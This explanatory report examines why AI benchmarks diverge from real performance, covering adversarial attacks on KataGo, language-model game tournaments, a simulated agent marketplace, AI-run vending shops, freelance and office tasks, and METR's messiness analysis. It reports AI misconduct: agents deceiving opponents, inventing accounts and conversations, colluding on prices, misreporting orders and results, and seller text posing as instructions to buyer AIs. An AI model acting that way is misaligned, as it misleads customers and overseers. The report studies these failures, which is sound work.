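The attacker beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, whom KataGo would beat easily, so the three form a cycle. Any ordinary tournament would still rank KataGo far above the attacker.

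Unlike many real opponents, the attacker could practice as often as it liked against a copy of its target that never changed. It did much worse without that practice, winning only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had never trained against. But one of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer.

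### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the attack was already under way. By May 2023, KataGo was strong enough to win all 50 test games against the original attacker with 32 search steps per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved versions, and it won 47% of games in which KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move.

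Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two other repairs. For one repair, they alternated nine times between training KataGo to beat the latest attacker and training the attacker to beat the new KataGo. For the other, they built a Go program with a different type of neural network, in case the usual type caused the weakness. Each row of the table shows the results of an attacker trained after the repair:

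| Repair | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on attack positions, to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on attack positions, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

None of the repairs stopped the attackers, but the rows can't be used to rank the repairs because the attackers had different amounts of training. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the original ring, and a human player would find all of them about equally easy to avoid.

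The repairs did make attacks harder. Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker against the program that had gone through nine rounds. The new attacker won 81% of games at 512 search steps but only 4% at 4,096. The original attacker had beaten the original KataGo almost every time at 4,096 steps.

Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one known attack takes few resources. This is a problem for benchmarks built from attacks, because a published list of attacks is itself a static test. A developer can train a system to pass it while leaving the system open to attacks that aren't on the list.

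### Finding patterns in language models

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so their win rates can't be applied to language models. But similar experiments with language models have found weaknesses. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, was trained on a negotiation game against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model set to reason only briefly. The small model did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to exploit the larger one, sometimes by misstating which side had the stronger hand. It did not learn to exploit agents that had been trained to cooperate only with partners who cooperated. It learned to cooperate with them instead, because that was its best option.

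*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) measures how predictable newer models are in matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose one of two options. One player wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. A predictable player loses money to anyone who spots the pattern. The study used half of each model's choices to pick the opponent's best reply and the other half to measure what that reply earned. Compared with what the opponent could expect if both sides played perfectly, the extra gain was 15.9% against Gemini 3.8 Flash, 25.8% against Claude Haiku 5.5 and 56.2% against Nemotron 3.5 Lightning.

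When the models could use a tool that produces random choices, the gains fell to 6.6% against Gemini and 13.7% against Nemotron, and disappeared against Haiku. Some of the weakness came from the models' setup and was easy to fix, as it was when shared tools helped teams of coding agents. These models are smaller and cheaper than the leading ones, so the results may not hold for those.

### Programs that compete over many rounds

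Coding benchmarks usually test whether a program works. *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2025) tested whether language models could write programs that beat a rival's. Eight models competed in pairs in six games, including poker and a battle between tanks. In each round, both models had up to 30 turns to edit their programs, which then played each other. The models could use the records of these games to improve their programs for the next round. There were 1,680 tournaments of 15 rounds each.

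Yang and colleagues chose the models for their strength on existing coding benchmarks, but their ratings differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with a rating of 1389, followed by GPT-5 with 1360 and o3 with 1343, while Qwen3 Coder came last with 952. A model with a 400-point lead wins about ten matches out of eleven. The order also changed from game to game. GPT-5 mini came second in poker and last in Core War, in which programs try to disable each other inside a simulated computer.

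Models rarely won the round after a loss. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of all rounds, but less than a third of those that followed a loss. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that models can't rethink a failed strategy. Stronger opponents must explain part of the drop, because a model that has just lost is more likely to be facing one. Their analysis of what the models did between rounds is better evidence. For every model outside the Claude family, more than 65% of rounds included edits that weren't based on the game records or on any test the model had run. Sonnet 4.5 was the only model that checked its changes in most rounds (56%).

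Letting models read their opponent's program brought no clear benefit. Sonnet 4.5 read it in 99.3% of rounds and its win rate fell by 1.8 points, while GPT-5 read it in 12.8% of rounds and gained 7.8 points.

*ProxyWar* (2026) reports that two models with similar scores on fixed coding tests, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-R1, can differ almost threefold in how often their programs win tournaments. Models specialized in coding won 23.6% of their matches on average, compared with 28.6% for general models and 31.6% for reasoning models. A program that works may still make poor decisions or run out of time, but a pass-or-fail test gives it the same score as a better one.

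Agents can also compete by setting problems for each other. In *SWE-Duel* (2026), 11 coding agents planted defects in software for the others to repair. An agent based on GPT-5.5 was best at repairs, fixing 98.3% of the defects it reviewed, but one based on Claude Opus 4.8 was best at creating defects that others couldn't fix. Solving problems and making them hard for a rival are therefore partly separate skills. They also seem related, because within one family of models, the same solver failed to fix the newest version's defects far more often than those of older versions.

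### Game tournaments

Game Arena, a platform run by Google DeepMind and Kaggle, has language models play games against one another directly. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, report results from early 2026 for chess, poker and Werewolf, a game in which eight players try to work out who among them is secretly on the other side. In poker, each pair of models played 20,000 hands and received each other's cards in a second run of the same deals, which reduces the effect of luck. Poker results are in big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) won per 100 hands:

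| Model | Chess rating | Poker winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 | −15.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1297 | +5.5 |
| o3 | 1009 | +29.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +46.6 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +17.6 |

Gemini 3 Pro came first in chess and Werewolf but lost money at poker. The rank correlation between chess and poker is only about 0.1 for the nine models whose ratings in both games appear in the report's text. No fixed benchmark could closely match both rankings, because the two are nearly uncorrelated.

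By November 2026, the platform had grown to ten games and 39 models. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) combines the results of 147,015 matches into one rating that weights each game equally. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 424 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 361, Claude Fable 5.2 with 356 and GPT-6 Astra with 313.

This is broadly the order that fixed benchmarks would suggest, with the newest large models at the top and small ones at the bottom. But there are exceptions among models of similar strength. Claude Opus 5.5 is rated 226, below its predecessor Opus 5 at 248, and GPT-5.5 is 82 points ahead of the newer GPT-6 Sol. These differences are too large to be due to chance. An overall rating can also hide opposite strengths. In an earlier release, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly the same rating, but Opus won at most of the board games and Sol won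 at poker and bargaining.

The combined ranking held up well when the field changed. After 16 newer models joined, none of the 15 unchanged models moved more than one place relative to the others. This supports the view that one ranking can predict most results, at least across many games and among rivals that aren't training to beat a particular model. Nobody in these tournaments trained a model to beat a specific opponent, as Wang and colleagues did against KataGo.

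### When the rivals are weak

A test with weak opponents can overstate ability, as can a test with none. Suppose an agent beats weak rivals 95% of the time and strong ones 30% of the time. It wins 82% of its matches if four-fifths of its rivals are weak, and 62.5% if half are. Ratings like those used in chess partly correct for this by giving less credit for beating a weak rival, but simple win totals don't.

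In the poker results, Grok 4 came third in total winnings but had a winning record in only three of its nine pairings. It owed much of its position to large wins in favorable matchups, and it won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, the weakest player overall. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) finds the same effect among agents trained specifically to play the card game Exploding Kittens, where the agent that wins the most games in total isn't the one that beats the most opponents.

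An entire group of competitors can also be weak. *Can Vibe Coding Beat Graduate CS Students?* (2025) compared 40 programs written by language models with programs written by students in a contest to bid for delivery jobs and plan the routes. Students' programs took the top five places in about 40,000 matches, and 33 of the 40 language-model programs lost to very simple ones, such as a program that always bids its expected cost. A tournament among only the 40 would still have produced a winner and a ranking, but it would not have shown that most of them were worse than a simple rule.

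A weak opponent can at least reveal basic failures. *LLM CHESS* (2025) lists 35 models that never won a game against a player that moves at random. They lost because they kept giving invalid instructions or used too many turns, not because the random player outplayed them.

### Security tests without defenders

In computer security tests, the missing opponent is the person defending the network. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI systems can carry out a whole cyberattack on "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks built by experts. One range simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps in 2 of 10 attempts, and only one model had done so before. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months* reports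 that two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, come close to completing the full simulation.

AISI says that its ranges lack active defenders, defensive software and any penalty for setting off an alarm. The results therefore show what a model can do on an undefended network. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that AISI considers it unclear how well these abilities would work against real-world systems.

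If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each of 32 steps, a model that always completes the undefended range would succeed only 19% of the time. With a 1% chance at each step, it would succeed 72% of the time. These figures assume that the chance stays fixed, but real defenders would change their behavior after the first warning.

But a model with a low success rate per attempt can still do harm. An attacker who succeeds 19% of the time and tries ten similar networks has an 88% chance of getting into at least one, if the attempts are independent. Some organizations have little monitoring, and for them the undefended range may be fairly realistic. The tests are better evidence about the risk to poorly defended networks than to well-defended ones.

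### A market full of agents

Markets contain rivals who compete for a customer and sellers who may try to deceive one. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which AI agents act for both customers and businesses. In the larger version, 100 customers deal with 300 businesses, either restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wants up to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent searches for businesses, exchanges messages with their agents, receives offers and pays for one. Its result is:

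Utility = (value × fit) − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't, and the value is twice the average price of the items. An agent that buys the wrong meal therefore loses the whole price.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents came very close to the highest possible total utility for customers when they were given the three best-matching businesses, but they did less well when they had to search for themselves. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total utility fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could choose from.

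The order of the search results made little difference to the leading models, but the order in which offers arrived made a very large one. Agents accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and almost never accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times. If the offers were equally good, the customer lost nothing when the agent took the first. The danger is that sellers would adapt, because a business facing such buyers gains more from answering quickly than from lowering its price.

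Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses make false claims in their descriptions. Some invented awards or customer reviews, some tried to frighten buyers away from competitors, and others included text that posed as instructions to the buyer's AI system. The models differed widely:

| Model | Effect of manipulation |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost none |
| GPT-4.1 | Little |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little, except from the strongest false instructions |
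| GPT-4o | Large; false instructions often captured all payments |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-4B | Large; invented awards and reviews also worked |

A test with only honest sellers would miss these differences. In the restaurant market with honest sellers, GPT-OSS-20B did better for its customers than GPT-4o, although both were easy to manipulate. A model could also avoid one weakness but have another. Sonnet 4.5 ignored the false claims but accepted the first offer every time in some conditions.

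All these models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. The sellers also used a fixed set of tactics, and nobody in the market learned from earlier sales. Sonnet 4.5's resistance is therefore comparable to the repaired KataGo's success against attackers it had already met. A seller in a real market could try thousands of descriptions and keep whichever sold the most.

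## Agents running shops and doing paid work

A shopkeeper has to deal with customers, suppliers and sometimes rivals while stock runs out and deliveries arrive late. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, has simulated this job and has also put AI agents in charge of real shops. Few other tests can be compared as directly with a real deployment in a setting where change and other agents both matter.

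### A vending machine with silent customers

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests how well AI agents run a simulated vending machine. Each agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It finds wholesalers, orders goods by email and sets prices, while a second agent stands in for the worker who restocks the machine. The score is the agent's final net worth, including unsold stock at the price the agent paid for it.

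Vending-Bench is dynamic, since sales, deliveries and fees continue on days when the agent only waits. But each action moves the clock forward by a set amount, from five minutes to five hours, so the agent's thinking takes no simulated time.

The other parties are simple. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies, using real information about each company. A formula replaces the customers and calculates a product's sales from its price, the day, the season, the weather and the variety on offer. If a drink sells 20 cans a day at its usual price, and sales fall by 1.5% for each 1% increase in price, a 10% increase cuts sales to 17 cans. The customers respond to prices but can't ask for a discount or lie.

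Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average net worth of $2,217.93 over five runs. A person who tried the job for five hours ended with $844.05. But all the models had runs that went badly. In one, Sonnet tried to stock the machine with goods that hadn't arrived, treated the business as a failure, and tried to contact the FBI when the $2 fee kept coming out of its account. Only one of the ten runs by the two best models ended with more than $500 in cash. In the most successful run, the model had put much of its money into stock, which a real shop might never sell.

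### The same job in an office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Anthropic's employees were the customers and could message the agent on Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop and played the part of the wholesalers.

The shop lost money. The table lists some of the agent's failures and whether Vending-Bench's design could have revealed them:

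| What the agent did | Could the simulation reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Gave discounts and free items to people who asked | No, customers can't write to the agent |
| Passed up $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online | No, customers can't make offers |
| Told customers to pay into an account it had made up | No, the machine takes the payments |
| Charged $3.00 for a drink that was free in a nearby fridge | No, the simulation has no other source of drinks |
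| Sold metal cubes for less than it had paid | Yes, the agent buys the stock and sets the prices |
| Invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee, then claimed to be a person in a blue blazer | Partly, some simulated runs ended in similar confusion |

When an employee pointed out that almost every customer qualified for the 25% staff discount, the agent announced a plan to end discount codes but was offering them again within days.

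A shop with small profit margins can't afford many customers who talk its agent into giving away goods. If 49 customers each bring in a profit of $1 and the fiftieth gets a $60 metal cube for free, the shop loses $11. A simulation with only the 49 ordinary customers would show a profit of $49.

One losing month is still weak evidence that the simulation was misleading. Two of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's five simulated runs also ended without a gain, so the real shop could have lost money even if Vending-Bench were perfectly accurate. The shop also used a different version of Claude, and its customers were unusual in that many immediately tried to make the agent misbehave. The way the shop failed is better evidence than the loss itself, because customers in the simulation could not ask for discounts.

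### What improved in the second phase

The shop did much better later in 2025. Loss-making weeks became rare after Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5 took over, according to *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's December report on the second phase. The business also expanded to New York and London.

By then the agent had better tools, which let it see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records, and collect payment before placing an order. According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was a simple procedure that required the agent to research costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

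Anthropic also added an AI "chief executive" to supervise the shopkeeper. Discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled. The executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents used the same model, so the executive shared many of the shopkeeper's weaknesses. As with the coding teams on CooperBench, adding an agent helped less than giving the agents the right tools and procedures.

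Employees could still mislead both agents. One employee suggested a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and the agents were ready to agree until a colleague told them that US law bans such contracts. Another employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole section of the company had voted on a name for the chief executive. The shopkeeper accepted this and later announced that a member of staff had been elected the real head of the business.

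Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters test both the old and the new setup in their newsroom. In *Andon Market opens in San Francisco*, Saporiti calls the experiment a financial failure because the reporters persuaded the agent to give snacks away.

The newsroom result suggests that some of the improvement at the shop in Anthropic's offices came from a change in its customers. The model, tools and procedures had all changed, but by Anthropic's account the customers had also begun to tire of pressing for deals. That could make a shop more profitable even if its agent were no better at refusing. In the newsroom, reporters who were new to pressing an agent for deals could still get free goods.

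### Simulated and real shops in 2026

Andon Labs has also made the simulation harder. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a version that lasts a full simulated year and draws on lessons from real shops. It adds delayed deliveries and hostile suppliers, who pose a similar problem to the dishonest sellers in Magentic Marketplace. In a competitive version, several agents each have their own machine. *AutoVend* (2026) lists this version alongside several newer simulations of shops and supermarkets.

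Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 played the competitive version of the vending simulation in the summer of 2026. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models could email one another under pseudonyms and began coordinating prices after learning that their machines would compete on the same busy street. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price but soon sold below it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. That is about five times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result in 2025, but the two versions differ in length and rules.

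The single-agent version can't reveal price fixing because the agent has no rivals to collude with. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* describes misconduct as more pronounced in the competitive version. It also notes that the models identified the setting as a simulation, so it is unclear whether they would do the same in a real business.

The real vending machines have also improved, according to Andon Labs, which runs them. The company had seven in the offices of AI-related companies by August 2025 (*Safety Report August 2025*, 2025). In June 2026, its chief executive, Lukas Petersson, told Lichtenberg (*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, 2026) that he doubted humans could run the machine at Anthropic much better. The article gives no profit figures to support this, and Andon Labs has an interest in the success of its shops.

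Results were more mixed when about 25 Fortune journalists tested Vendo, an Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for a conference. Vendo refused to buy firearms or marijuana, and it rejected an order supported by a forged letter on hotel letterhead, a kind of deception that had worked on earlier agents. But when dozens of requests came in at the same time, it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't. It ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived barely in time. Vending-Bench's customers don't talk to the agent, so they can't test how it handles deception or many simultaneous requests.

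Larger shops have been harder to run. In April 2026, Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop, and told it to make a profit. According to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human employees greet customers and fill the shelves. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna made mistakes with employees' schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. The title of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) suggests that some of the excess was candles.

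An early account, *When an AI agent opens a new store*, reports that the shop's revenue was only $2,000. In it, Axel Backlund, Andon Labs' other founder, suggests that Luna can do each task on its own but may lack the strategic ability to make a profit. If so, a benchmark that tested buying, pricing and hiring separately would have overstated how well Luna could run a shop. But a new shop may also lose money at first under a human manager, and Andon Labs had no similar human-run shop for comparison.

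Both simulated and real results have improved since early 2025, at least for vending machines. Nobody has published results for the same model in matching simulated and real shops, or for several models in the same real shop, so it is impossible to tell whether the gap between simulated and real performance has closed, or whether Vending-Bench ranks models in the same order as real shops would.

### Freelance projects without the client

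*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of paid work. Its 240 projects include product animations, floor plans, video games and interactive charts, and most came from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace. The projects took the original freelancers 28.9 hours on average, and the median price was $200.

The AI agent gets the client's brief and any accompanying files. Human evaluators then compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects (six out of 240). In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

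These figures cover only part of the job market, because Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires contact with clients, teamwork or access to a client's live services. They also excluded work that takes time to judge, such as improving a website's position in search results. These rules removed whole categories, including customer service, project management and recruiting. They checked that each brief contained everything the agent needed and told the agents not to ask questions.

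The Remote Labor Index is a static, single-agent benchmark made from real projects, so the 2.5% score can't be evidence that agents fail because of changing environments or other people. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' submissions, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. One common failure was a video much shorter than the client had asked for, such as eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

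For the same reason, the rise to 41.3% can't show how Fable 5.2 would handle a client who changes the brief halfway through. If a third of all freelance jobs needed something the index leaves out, an agent that completes 41.3% of the other jobs could complete anywhere from 28% to 61% of all jobs, depending on how it does on that third. Mazeika and colleagues warn that an agent with a perfect score could still do worse than people on the excluded work.

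Leaving out the client may also make the projects harder. A freelancer can usually ask what a vague instruction means, or show the client a draft and correct it, but the agents had to guess and deliver a finished product. Agents could therefore score higher on a version of the index with a client who answers questions, provided that they ask, although the developers on ττ-bench seldom did.

### Epoch AI's own work

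Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own office, using the standards it applies to its employees. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models met, on average, 65% of the items on a task's checklist.

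A second round in November tested newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the employee standard and that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra. The two scored about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Fable 5.2's index score as 174, a record at the time.

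| Model | Round | Capabilities index | Epoch's own tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October | 166 | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 169 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 174 | 82% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | About 174 | 65% |

If the two rounds are comparable, OpenAI's newer model gained about five points on the index and none on Epoch's tasks, while Anthropic's gained eight points on the index and 17 on the tasks. A company that chose between the November models by their index scores would have missed a large difference in their results on Epoch's tasks. But with only about 11 tasks, a few unusually good or bad results could account for much of the gap.

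Little of the gap seems to involve changing conditions or other agents. Hong and colleagues describe mainly failures of judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart too cluttered to read easily. An agent can make these mistakes while working alone in an unchanging environment.

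Models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, and worse on tasks that required taste or judgement. Epoch removed one simple charting task from the test because it had become too easy, and now partly automates that step in its daily work. The gap between benchmarks and paid work can therefore close on individual tasks while the average score stays well below the human standard.

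### Other explanations for a lower score

Besides changing conditions and the presence of other people, four things could make an agent do worse at real work than on a benchmark. The real task may have a less clear goal, it may depend on information the agent never receives, its graders may be stricter, and the agent may have worse tools. The table shows how much each could contribute to three gaps: between Vending-Bench and the first office shop, between ordinary benchmarks and the Remote Labor Index, and between Epoch's index and its own tasks.

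| Explanation | Office shop | Remote Labor Index | Epoch's own tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change or other agents | Likely | Ruled out | Unlikely |
| Unclear goals | Unlikely | Possible | Likely |
| Missing context | Possible | Unlikely | Possible |
| Stricter grading | Unlikely | Likely | Likely |
| Worse tools | Likely | Possible | Possible |

Of the three, the shops make it easiest to rule out unclear goals and stricter grading, because the agent's aim was to make money in both the simulation and the office. It is much harder to separate the effect of customers from that of tools. Anthropic blames the first shop's losses partly on missing business software and partly on training that made Claude too eager to please. The second phase did better, but both the software and the model had changed by then.

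Mazeika and colleagues ran GPT-5 on the Remote Labor Index in two setups, as a limited check on how much tools mattered. It completed 1.7% of the projects when it worked through typed commands and 0.8% when it controlled a computer screen. Both scores are so low that the choice between these setups can't explain most of the failures, though better tools of another kind might have helped. Strict grading remains a strong candidate explanation, because a client can reject a logo for looking amateurish, while an automatic test usually checks only what its author thought to specify.

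Epoch graded Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra by the same standard, so strict grading alone would have lowered both scores. It could produce the 17-point gap between them only if it penalized mistakes that one model makes more often, such as settling for a first attempt.

Vending-Bench could support a much better comparison if its customers could write to the agent. Testers could run the same model with the present customer formula, then with customers who make honest requests, and finally with customers who bargain and lie, while keeping the suppliers, tools and scoring the same. Any drop in score between the first and second runs would show how much dealing with customers' requests hurts performance, and any further drop in the third would show the added effect of bargaining and lying. Repeating the test with several models would show whether the model that earns the most from silent customers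 is also the hardest to fool.

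## Whether messier tasks change the measured pace of progress

In 2025, METR compared AI progress on the tidier and messier halves of its tasks and found no difference in pace. The pace matters for forecasting because AI systems may do worse at messy real work than on benchmarks. If they improve equally fast at both, a forecaster can follow the benchmark trend and add a fixed delay. If they improve more slowly at real work, the delay grows every year. METR's result is fairly good evidence about moderately messy tasks that one agent can do alone. It is much weaker evidence about changing environments and multi-agent settings, because METR's tasks involved little change in the environment and no other agents.

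### How the time horizon works

To estimate an AI agent's time horizon, Kwa and colleagues first timed skilled people on each task. They then ran the agent on each task about eight times and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the agent's chance of success, and t is the time the task takes people, averaged over their successful attempts. The two fitted numbers are h, the agent's time horizon, and β, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. If a task is as long as the horizon, the logarithms cancel and p is 50%.

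A model's 50% horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time. The tasks it completes 80% of the time are four to six times shorter. An agent with a one-hour horizon might therefore complete 80% of 12-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks. The best model in the paper, o3, had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

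In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the paper's main authors explains that the horizon describes how much human labor a model can replace half the time. A horizon of 110 minutes doesn't mean that o3 can work that long without help. Models usually finish such tasks much faster than people do.

### How METR scored messiness

METR's shortest tasks take people only seconds, so Kwa and colleagues scored messiness on the roughly 100 longer ones. Two contractors and a researcher judged which of the 16 factors each task had. Three of the factors relate to change or to other agents:

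| Factor | A task has it if |
|---|---|
| Dynamic environment | For a significant part of the task, the environment changes in ways that matter to success even if the agent does nothing |
| Real-time coordination | The agent has to coordinate in real time with other agents or services, or manage several running processes at once |
| Is suboptimal behavior exploited | The agent or its output competes against agents or programs that take advantage of its weaknesses |

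The last two definitions are broad. An agent that runs several training experiments at once meets the second without interacting with anyone else, and the opponent in the third can be a simple program. The other 13 factors include unusual constraints, irreversible mistakes and having no way to check an answer.

The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. For comparison, Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

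### How much messiness lowers success

Messier tasks tend to take longer, so comparing success rates alone would mix the effects of messiness and length. Kwa and colleagues therefore compared each task's success rate with the rate predicted from its length, and called the difference "excess success". On HCAST, which supplies most of the longer tasks, excess success was about 8.1% lower for each extra point of messiness. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation in excess success (R² = 0.251).

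The paper defines excess success in two ways, which give the 8.1% different meanings. The caption of the graph of excess success against messiness defines it as the actual success rate minus the predicted rate, so the drop would be in percentage points. An appendix defines it as that difference divided by the predicted rate, so the drop would be relative. An earlier version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), has the same conflict within a single caption, which describes a subtraction but refers readers to a section that defines the ratio. The 8.1% is more likely to mean percentage points, because both versions describe a subtraction beside the graph.

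The choice makes a large difference for the messiest tasks. The table shows drops in the predicted success rate, starting from a task of average messiness with a rate of 50%. It uses METR's formula to convert each drop into the increase in task length that would lower the rate by the same amount, assuming that the 80% horizon is one-fifth as long as the 50% horizon.

| Extra messiness | Success if 8.1% means points | Same effect as a task | Success if 8.1% is relative | Same effect as a task |
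|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 41.9% | 1.5 times longer | 46.0% | 1.2 times longer |
| 5 points | 9.5% | 14 times longer | 29.8% | 2.7 times longer |

METR's messiest task scores roughly five points above its average task, so extending the line further means extrapolating beyond the data. A rise from 3 points to 10, a score within the range for a research paper, would lower a 50% success rate to 22% if the drop is relative. If the drop is in percentage points, the success rate would fall to −7%, which is impossible.

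Kwa and colleagues also warn that they picked the factors partly because they expected them to make tasks harder for the models of the time. This probably makes the link between messiness and failure look stronger than it is. It also makes the 8.1% a poor guide to models released much earlier or later.

One small trial had the opposite result, which suggests that making a task harder for people doesn't necessarily make it harder for an AI agent. The original task asked for a fact from "the AR report", which was in a set of folders. In the messier version, the folders and files had meaningless names, and the instructions no longer mentioned the report. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing because the report was called "ARA report", and guessed. Without the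 name, it searched more widely. The trial had only about a hundred runs, so the rise could be due to chance, but the wider search is a plausible explanation.

### What the equal gains can reveal

On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the tidier and the messier half. The exact period is uncertain because the earlier version of the paper gives the same dates, but its graph covers only 2023 and 2024. Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau or a much slower trend on the messier tasks.

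If the pace of progress had been very different across the whole messier half, the difference would probably have been visible. Suppose success on the tidier tasks rose from 20% to 60%, while the messier tasks started at 10%. If the horizon on the messier tasks had doubled half as many times as on the tidier ones, METR's formula would put their final success rate at about 21%. That rise of 11 points is far below the 40 that METR found.

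The comparison is much less sensitive to any single factor. METR added the factors together and published no separate result for changing environments or coordination. Suppose the messier half had 50 tasks, 5 of them with a changing environment, and success rose by only 11 points on those 5 but by 40 on the rest. The average for the half would still rise by 37 points, which is hard to distinguish from 40 with so few tasks. A task that is new, hard to check and impossible to restart also gets the same score of 3 as one with a changing environment, a partner and a rival.

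None of the factors could show the effect of other autonomous agents, because no task included any. The closest were five tasks in which the AI agent had to write code that would hold up against an adversary. Kwa and colleagues report that models had improved greatly on tasks that required defeating an opposing strategy. This is weak evidence against the idea that progress is slower in competition, but they chose to examine those tasks because newer models had done much better on them.

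The one-hour limit also matters because very few of METR's short tasks had a high messiness score, so the comparison is mostly between tidy tasks and slightly less tidy ones. Messiness is more common among longer tasks, but there were fewer of them to compare. *How to game the METR plot*, which criticizes the conclusions people draw from METR's graph, counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, so an even split would leave seven in each half. The best models were passing through that range in 2025.

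Publishing a result for each factor might not settle the question either. In 2026, a researcher had GPT-5.4 grade METR's longer tasks on about 25 other features, such as whether an agent could check its own score with little effort. Almost none of the features explained which tasks were unexpectedly hard for four recent models. The researcher attributed this mainly to the limits of the method and the data. None of the features was about changing environments or other agents.

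### A lower level and a slower pace

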